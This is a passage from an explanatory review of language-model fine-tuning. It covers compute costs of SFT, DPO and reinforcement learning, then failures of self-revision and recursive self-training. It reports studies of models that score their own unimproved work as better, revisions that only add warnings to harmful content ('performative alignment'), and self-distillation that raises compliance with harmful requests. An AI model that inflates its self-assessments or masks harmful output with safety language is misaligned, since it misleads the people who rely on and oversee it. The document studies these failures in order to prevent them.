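| *Safety Mid-Training* | 6 | – | 68–76 |
| *Glasseek* | 240 | – | 1,536 |
| *AnesTRACE* | 34 | 4 | – |
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | 17,205 | – | 763 |

The figures are GPU-hours, and the GPUs differ between projects. In the first five rows, reinforcement learning used 6 to 29 times as many GPU-hours as SFT. The usual order is reversed in the last two rows because of the amount of training. The anaesthesia project ran DPO on only about 4,000 pairs, and the Indian-language project released a model after a long SFT curriculum and just 40 steps of reinforcement learning.

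*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* is the best check on the formulas for SFT and DPO because it used the same task and three passes through the data for both. DPO took 3.0 times as long as SFT, close to the 2.7 times calculated in the worked example for training alone. SFT also produced the most accurate models, but on this task it could learn from known correct answers.

The formulas are much less accurate for reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT covered about 1.7 billion tokens and reinforcement learning trained on about 679 million. Reinforcement learning took about 57 times as many GPU-hours per training token as SFT, though generating each token and then training on it should take less than twice as many operations. Some of the generated answers may not have been used for training, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

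Generating answers is slow mainly because a model writes one token at a time, while it can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Extra processors cannot remove this delay from any single answer, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026). Answers also vary in length, so a few long ones can hold up a batch. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the GPUs that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for new answers. DPO avoids these delays during training. Besta and colleagues describe its computation as similar to SFT's but "not free", because it still needs the reference model and two answers per prompt.

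Revision also requires slow generation. In the worked example, the model writes 1,000 tokens per prompt for revision, 800 for DPO and 1,200 for RLHF, so revision probably takes longer relative to DPO than you would expect from the operation counts. But developers can have the model write all the revisions before training starts, using whatever other hardware is available, so the training GPUs don't have to wait.

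None of the SFT figures in the table includes the computation used to produce the answers. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer to generate and filter data for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, compared with 1.5 million for all the final training runs, including pretraining. The supercomputer's GPUs were a different, lower-powered type, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but training time alone clearly leaves out much of the computation SFT needs.

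### Experiments and engineering

The final run usually uses a small part of the total compute. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs accounted for 93% of the GPU-hours spent on SFT, 97% of those spent on DPO and about 92% of those spent on reinforcement learning. DPO's final runs used little compute, but the team spent about 34 GPU-hours on other attempts for every GPU-hour spent on them.

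Evaluating the trained models also takes computation. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) used 410 GPU-hours to evaluate a 0.6-billion-parameter model, more than the 234 it used for training. For a 4-billion-parameter model, evaluation took 723 GPU-hours and training took 1,787. The study trained Qwen3 models on preference data created for Olmo 3, so it didn't need to collect new comparisons.

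*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each training stage took for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. SFT took about two days, including a test of four learning rates in parallel. DPO needed about 18 hours for a full set of learning rates, but cluster problems stretched it over several days. Reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which the team lost to instability. The team later continued the best run for another 21 days to produce an improved model.

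Reinforcement learning also requires more engineering. Developers have to coordinate text generation, scoring and training, and repeatedly send the updated model to the GPUs that generate text. Ettinger and colleagues report that improving their software made reinforcement learning four times as fast, but a small team using standard tools may not be able to match that speedup.

### Waiting for labels

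For a project as small as the worked example, human labels would cost far more than computation. At the speed of Olmo 3's pretraining, about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per GPU, each of the three methods would take between 3 and 8 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, this would cost between about $7 and $15. Even at a fiftieth of that speed, RLHF's computation would cost about $750, while 50,000 human comparisons at the $1.30 each mentioned earlier would cost $65,000. Whether people or a model judge the answers therefore affects the budget much more than the choice of training loss.

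The balance between compute and labelling costs is different for large reasoning models. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 96,000 GPU-hours, or about $190,000 at roughly $2 per GPU-hour, and its rewards needed little new human labelling.

Human labels also take time to collect. If each comparison takes a minute, ten people working full time would need about two weeks to make 50,000 comparisons. By then the developers may have a newer model, whose answers differ from the ones people compared. If the developers' aims change, they may need to spend that time again collecting new labels, whereas a model can write new revisions under changed principles in hours or days.

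## What goes wrong when a model learns from its own text?

A model that learns from its own text can pass on the faults of a weak reviser, miss errors it tends to make, and magnify small changes over repeated training. The worst published results come from small revisers and from many rounds of training without an outside check. Most remedies add something from outside the model, such as a separate filter or a fixed earlier version of it.

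### Constitutional AI with 8 billion parameters

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, which had first learned to follow instructions from a public dataset. In the first stage, the model revised each of its answers to harmful questions once, and Zhang ran SFT on about 10,000 of the revisions. In the second stage, GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two answers to each question, and Zhang used DPO on about 5,000 pairs instead of reinforcement learning.

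| Measure | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Successful attacks fell by 40.8%, and the average helpfulness score on MT-Bench fell by 9.8%. The training probably damaged the model's ability to continue a conversation, since most of the loss was in the second turn. Zhang suggests that the model lost helpfulness by declining toxic questions, but the questions in MT-Bench are ordinary.

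The final model also repeated itself. In one example, it kept offering further help and wishing the user a great day with a smiley. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in many of the revisions. A model that learns to repeat what it has just written can easily get stuck. If each closing phrase has a 50% chance of leading to another, the model adds one extra phrase on average, but if the chance is 95%, it adds 19.

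Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The experiment can't establish that, because it tested only one model size. It also compared the model only before and after the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from SFT on the revisions and how much from DPO.

In a 2026 student project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang tried to remedy the problem by using GPT-4o-mini to remove repetitive loops, emojis and cut-off endings from the data. Zhang instructed it to keep the meaning and never to turn a refusal into a helpful answer or the reverse. GPT-4o-mini cleaned the revisions before SFT. It also cleaned the paired answers before DPO, because the fine-tuned model could have reintroduced the repetition.

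The project reports stable training with no collapse, but its evidence is training curves. The loss fell, and the share of pairs the model ranked correctly rose from 32% to 68%. These figures measure how the model scores finished texts, whereas loops appear when it writes its own. Zhang had prepared tests of repetition, helpfulness and resistance to attacks but had not yet run them. Cleaning the data takes little effort and is a sensible precaution, but this project doesn't show that it prevents collapse.

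### Missed harms and added warnings

A model's revised answer can also be cleanly written but still harmful. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse by removing one direction from its activations. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts, criticised its answers and rewrote them. They examined the revisions but did not train on them.

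The two Llama-based models improved most, and R1-Llama, the one trained to reason, removed all harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to detect the harm, and some critiques included suggestions for improving a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often detected the harm but added a warning instead of removing the harmful content.

A revision that only adds a warning to a harmful answer is an especially bad training target because it looks safer than it is. SFT would teach the model to produce both the warning and the harmful content. Srivastava and Aggarwal use the term "performative alignment" for a model that learns safety language without understanding it.

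The differences between the models partly reflect how the researchers prepared them. Suppressing refusals lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but lowered Llama 3.1's by less than one point. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, but it could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so a different critique prompt might have worked better.

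Prompt wording did help with the opposite problem, needless revision. In informal testing, Chacón Menke and Tan found that the models left harmless answers unchanged more reliably when the prompt listed the kinds of harm and recommended refusal only "if necessary". *Reflect*'s threshold and SEFT's no-revision label serve the same purpose. But none of these safeguards helps when the model fails to detect a bad draft.

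### The claim about 50 billion parameters

Srivastava and Aggarwal say that revision typically works only in models with more than about 50 billion parameters, and that smaller models often make an answer less coherent even when they follow the principles. They cite no data for the 50 billion figure. It is close to the 52 billion parameters of the largest model in Constitutional AI, but that model's success doesn't show that smaller ones fail.

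Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that models trained with RLHF could avoid harmful outputs on request once they had at least 22 billion parameters. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested seven models on questions about social stereotypes. Instructions to avoid bias improved the answers of every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters but worsened those of a model with 1 billion parameters.

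Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that had gone through careful safety training, beat even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one of the two benchmarks, so training can evidently matter more than size. But the task was easier than revision, because the model only had to choose a neutral pronoun or say that the question had no clear answer. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that models have little moral sensitivity and make poor use of outside feedback.

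Even smaller models can write useful safety data if they are told which prompts are harmful. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told reasoning models that a prompt was harmful and that they should refuse it. A frozen copy of each model wrote the answers, and a separate guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, filtered out any it classified as unsafe. They then ran SFT on the remaining answers, mixed with the model's normal answers to harmless prompts.

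| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench, before | After | Reasoning score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68% | 40% | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 29% | 64.9 | 64.4 |

After training on its own text, the smallest model still gave harmful answers 40% of the time, but it was clearly safer than before and reasoned almost as well. For this model, the whole procedure took about a seventh as long as GRPO and improved safety more.

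The *ThinkSafe* paper also explains why filtering a model's own answers should disturb it so little. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the original model's answers that the filter accepts, and let $\pi_0^+$ be the distribution of those accepted answers. Any other distribution $r$ that contains only acceptable answers satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_0^+)$$

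The first term is the same for every choice of $r$, and the second is zero only when $r = \pi_0^+$. Filtered answers from the original model therefore satisfy the filter with the smallest change. When the filter accepts 90% of answers, that change is only 0.11. On harmful prompts the filter may accept hardly any answers, so the researchers added the instruction to refuse, which moves the target somewhat further from the original model.

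There is no good evidence for a threshold at 50 billion parameters. SEFT's trained 7-billion-parameter reviser also improved poor answers. A reviser has to find the fault, know how to repair it and write clean text, and a model of a given size may be good at one of these and bad at another. Reading a few hundred of a model's revisions should be a better way to judge how well it revises than looking at its size.

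### How a model overrates its revisions

Even a model that revises well may score its new answer higher when the answer hasn't improved. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models repeatedly criticise and revise their own work, accepting a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. They defined self-bias as the model's average score for its own text minus the text's true score. Translations were scored on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect.

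A graduate student rated samples of 50 translations from Yoruba to English to check three of the models:

| Model | Self-bias before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The models' scores for their own work rose, but the human ratings showed no measurable improvement. In one example, GPT-4 had to translate a sentence about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. It first translated this as four rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. Two revisions later, the diabetes error remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave its translation a perfect 0.

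Some of this growth would occur even with an unbiased judge. If a judge makes random errors, the answer it scores highest tends to be one it has overrated. When the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the answers are equally good, the top-scoring answer is overrated by about 5 points on average if there are four answers, and by about 10 if there are 32. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when models chose the best of their own samples, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models. Llama 2 7B's bias rose from 8.8 with one sample to 20.9 with 32.

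Random error explains only part of the problem. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated translations from another system. When they paraphrased those translations in their own style, the true quality fell, and their scores became more generous relative to it. Revision also made the text more fluent and easier to understand, so a reader who checks only how well a revision reads could overrate it too.

Disguising who wrote a text does not reliably stop model judges from favouring their own answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this preference, but it returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. The judges apparently respond to content as well as wording.

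The bias doesn't appear in every task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain word. They showed four models corrections to their own drafts and to other models' drafts, after the program had confirmed that the corrections were valid. Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the corrections to their own drafts and 20.4% of those to other models' drafts. The gap could easily be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out effects below about 13 percentage points. Some models were also much stricter than others when judging drafts they hadn't written, which makes the comparison less exact.

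Simple corrections depend little on taste, so this result doesn't contradict the findings on translation. It suggests that models adopt a good correction fairly readily when someone supplies it, but finding the error is harder.

### Errors that a model corrects only in other people's text

A model sometimes has the knowledge to correct its own error but doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the beginning of the model's own answer. The self-correction blind spot is

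$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its rate of recovering from errors when they appear in its own answers instead of in users' messages. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 20% of those in its own answers has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

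Tsui had inserted these errors. When models had made the errors naturally and left them uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when the same text came from a user. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case presenting a draft as someone else's work would help only a little.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A critique request may have a similar effect, since it also interrupts the answer and asks the model to check it. SFT on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Tsui found that ordinary SFT datasets contain almost no such corrections, whereas data from reasoning models contain many. Self-revised data usually contain almost none either, because developers delete the draft and critique before training. SFT on these data may therefore improve a model's answers without improving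 its ability to critique them in the next round.

### Why the filter should come from outside

Errors that a reviser misses go straight into the training data. Suppose a model revises 1,000 harmful drafts. It overlooks the harm in 300, adds only a warning to 140 and properly repairs 560. A filter then rejects 5% of the safe answers and 90% of the harmful ones that it can recognise. If the reviser does the filtering, it overlooks the same 300 answers again:

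| Filter | Safe answers kept | Harmful answers kept | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 440 | 44% |
| The reviser itself | 532 | 314 | 37% |
| A separate model that can recognise all the harms | 532 | 44 | 8% |

A separate model will share some of the reviser's blind spots, because developers train many models on similar data. It still helps if its errors differ enough from the reviser's.

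Outside feedback can improve the revision as well as the filtering. Xu and colleagues gave the models feedback from a separate evaluator that could see a correct translation. The evaluator reported the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. GPT-4 then changed "diabetic rats" back to "healthy mice", and the human score rose from −11 to −1. Translation quality also improved for all three models tested. This setup is close to the best possible case, since developers rarely have a correct answer for every prompt.

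Larger models may need less outside help. In the same study, the self-bias of Llama 2 70B levelled off after about five rounds, while the self-bias of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

### Model collapse

Repeated training creates problems that a single round of revision does not. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when each generation of a model learns from text written by the previous one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) includes repeated fine-tuning in this definition and says that collapse becomes inevitable when training uses only synthetic data, and that recovery is then nearly impossible.

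*Context Collapse* (2026) explains that rare kinds of text disappear first. If 1% of a model's answers use an unusual but useful approach, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A model trained only on that sample may stop using the approach, and later models trained on its answers then have no examples to relearn it from.

Fresh data prevents this by repeatedly supplying what the model would otherwise lose. Suppose every original answer has a useful feature, and each model omits it from 10% of the answers in which its training data would have included it. The share of training answers with the feature then depends on what developers do with the original data:

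| Training data | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's answers | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| All earlier data plus the latest answers | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Half original-quality data, half the latest answers | 95% | 92% | 91% |

Keeping the earlier data slows the decline, and adding a constant share of good outside data stops it at about 91%. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar findings from earlier research, in which accumulating real and synthetic data prevented collapse but replacing old data did not. It warns that this result comes from simplified linear models.

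The most alarming results call for the same caution. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of large-scale pretraining on natural text mixed with the right kind of synthetic data could help substantially. Models trained on textbook-style synthetic data did show some of the predicted harm, so the type of synthetic text matters as well as the amount.

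Average scores can also fail to show the damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimated how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct had mastered separate mathematical skills before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. Skills that were already strong tended to improve while weak ones deteriorated, so accumulating a model's own answers is not enough to prevent the damage.

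New prompts make self-revised data only partly new, because the same model still writes the answers. Human-written answers, answers from a different model and answers that pass an independent test add more outside information. Constitutional AI's unrevised answers to ordinary requests helped preserve helpfulness, but they came from the same model as the revisions, so they would offer little protection over many rounds.

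### Progressive misalignment

Repeated training can also remove safety behaviour while the model's other abilities stay intact. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (October 2026) reported this in two 14-billion-parameter models in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They used the self-distillation described earlier, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its context. After every update, the new model became the teacher.

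The training used 20 harmful prompts, and each model initially answered all of them safely. The extra text was the same short cue for every prompt. Two of the cues, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", were harmless, and adding them to a prompt didn't make the original models more willing to help with harmful requests. A third, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

SORRY-Bench measures how often a model complies with 440 harmful requests. When the cue was "Excellent" and the student trained on the teacher's answers, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. On-policy training, in which the student wrote the answers, raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57%. With the owl cue, on-policy training raised Qwen3's compliance to 73%. The cue to refuse lowered misalignment or left it about the same.

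These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers reported results from the point in training when misalignment was highest on separate validation questions. Much longer training made the models produce nonsense. Misalignment increased more in larger Qwen3 models. Training made the 0.6-billion-parameter model slightly safer, but it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's compliance by 64 percentage points. Larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, which gives self-distillation more to amplify. A larger model may write better revisions, but it isn't safer in this respect.

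The researchers hypothesize that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words, and that repeated training amplifies the change. For example, if the cue adds 0.1 to the log-odds of starting an answer by agreeing to help, and the model initially does so 1% of the time, a student that matches a fixed teacher would end at 1.1%. If each student became the next teacher, 50 rounds of perfect matching would add 5 to the log-odds and raise the rate to 60%. The real process must be less direct, because the cues did not initially make the models more compliant.

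Two controls support the idea that the changing teacher caused the increase in compliance. Ordinary SFT on the original teacher's 20 safe answers slightly reduced compliance, and self-distillation with a teacher frozen at its original state did not increase it.

The effect also appeared with more natural feedback. In the on-policy runs, a simulated user praised whatever the model wrote, including its refusals, and Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In the runs that trained on the teacher's answers, the user only stated a preference for clear and useful explanations before the model answered, and compliance rose to as much as 64%. The on-policy setup resembles the method described earlier for learning from users' follow-up messages, but that research reported little effect on alignment. A user who praises everything gives the model no correction once its answers become harmful.

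### How this differs from revision under a constitution

Progressive misalignment seems to occur because the training targets drift as the student learns. This can't happen in one round of constitutional revision, because the reviser stays fixed while it writes the data. Even Constitutional AI's four revisions all took place before training. The added text also differs, since a principle against harm encourages safe answers, much like the cue to refuse.

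The risk returns if developers use each fine-tuned model as the reviser for the next round. A strong safety principle may keep the process from going wrong, but a constitution also contains principles about tone and helpfulness, whose effects over many rounds are harder to predict. None of these experiments included repeated critique and revision under a constitution, so it is unknown how far the result applies there.

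Mixing in harmless prompts gave little protection. The researchers kept the total at 20 prompts, used "Excellent" as the cue and varied the share of harmful ones:

| Training prompts | Phi-4, teacher's answers | Phi-4, on-policy | Qwen3, teacher's answers | Qwen3, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 26% | 31% | 31% |
| 75% harmful | 99% | 79% | 88% | 49% |
| 50% harmful | 94% | 98% | 84% | 48% |
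| 25% harmful | 90% | 75% | 72% | 14% |

Compliance rose in all but one case. Each figure comes from a single trained model, and the training settings varied, so small differences mean little. The model also wrote the answers to the harmless prompts under the same cue, so the experiment did not test adding independent data. Reusing safe answers from a fixed source in every round might work better.

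The better-supported remedy is to run few rounds and keep the reviser fixed. SEFT also found no benefit from repeated revision, so developers may lose little by stopping early. If they need another round, they can use the original reviser instead of the newly trained model.

They also need to test safety directly after each round. The misaligned models did as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions, and the initial training answers were all safe, so neither general benchmarks nor a check of those answers would have revealed the problem. A fixed set of harmful requests that never appears in training, with a separate model or person to judge the answers, would have shown compliance rising long before it reached 90%.
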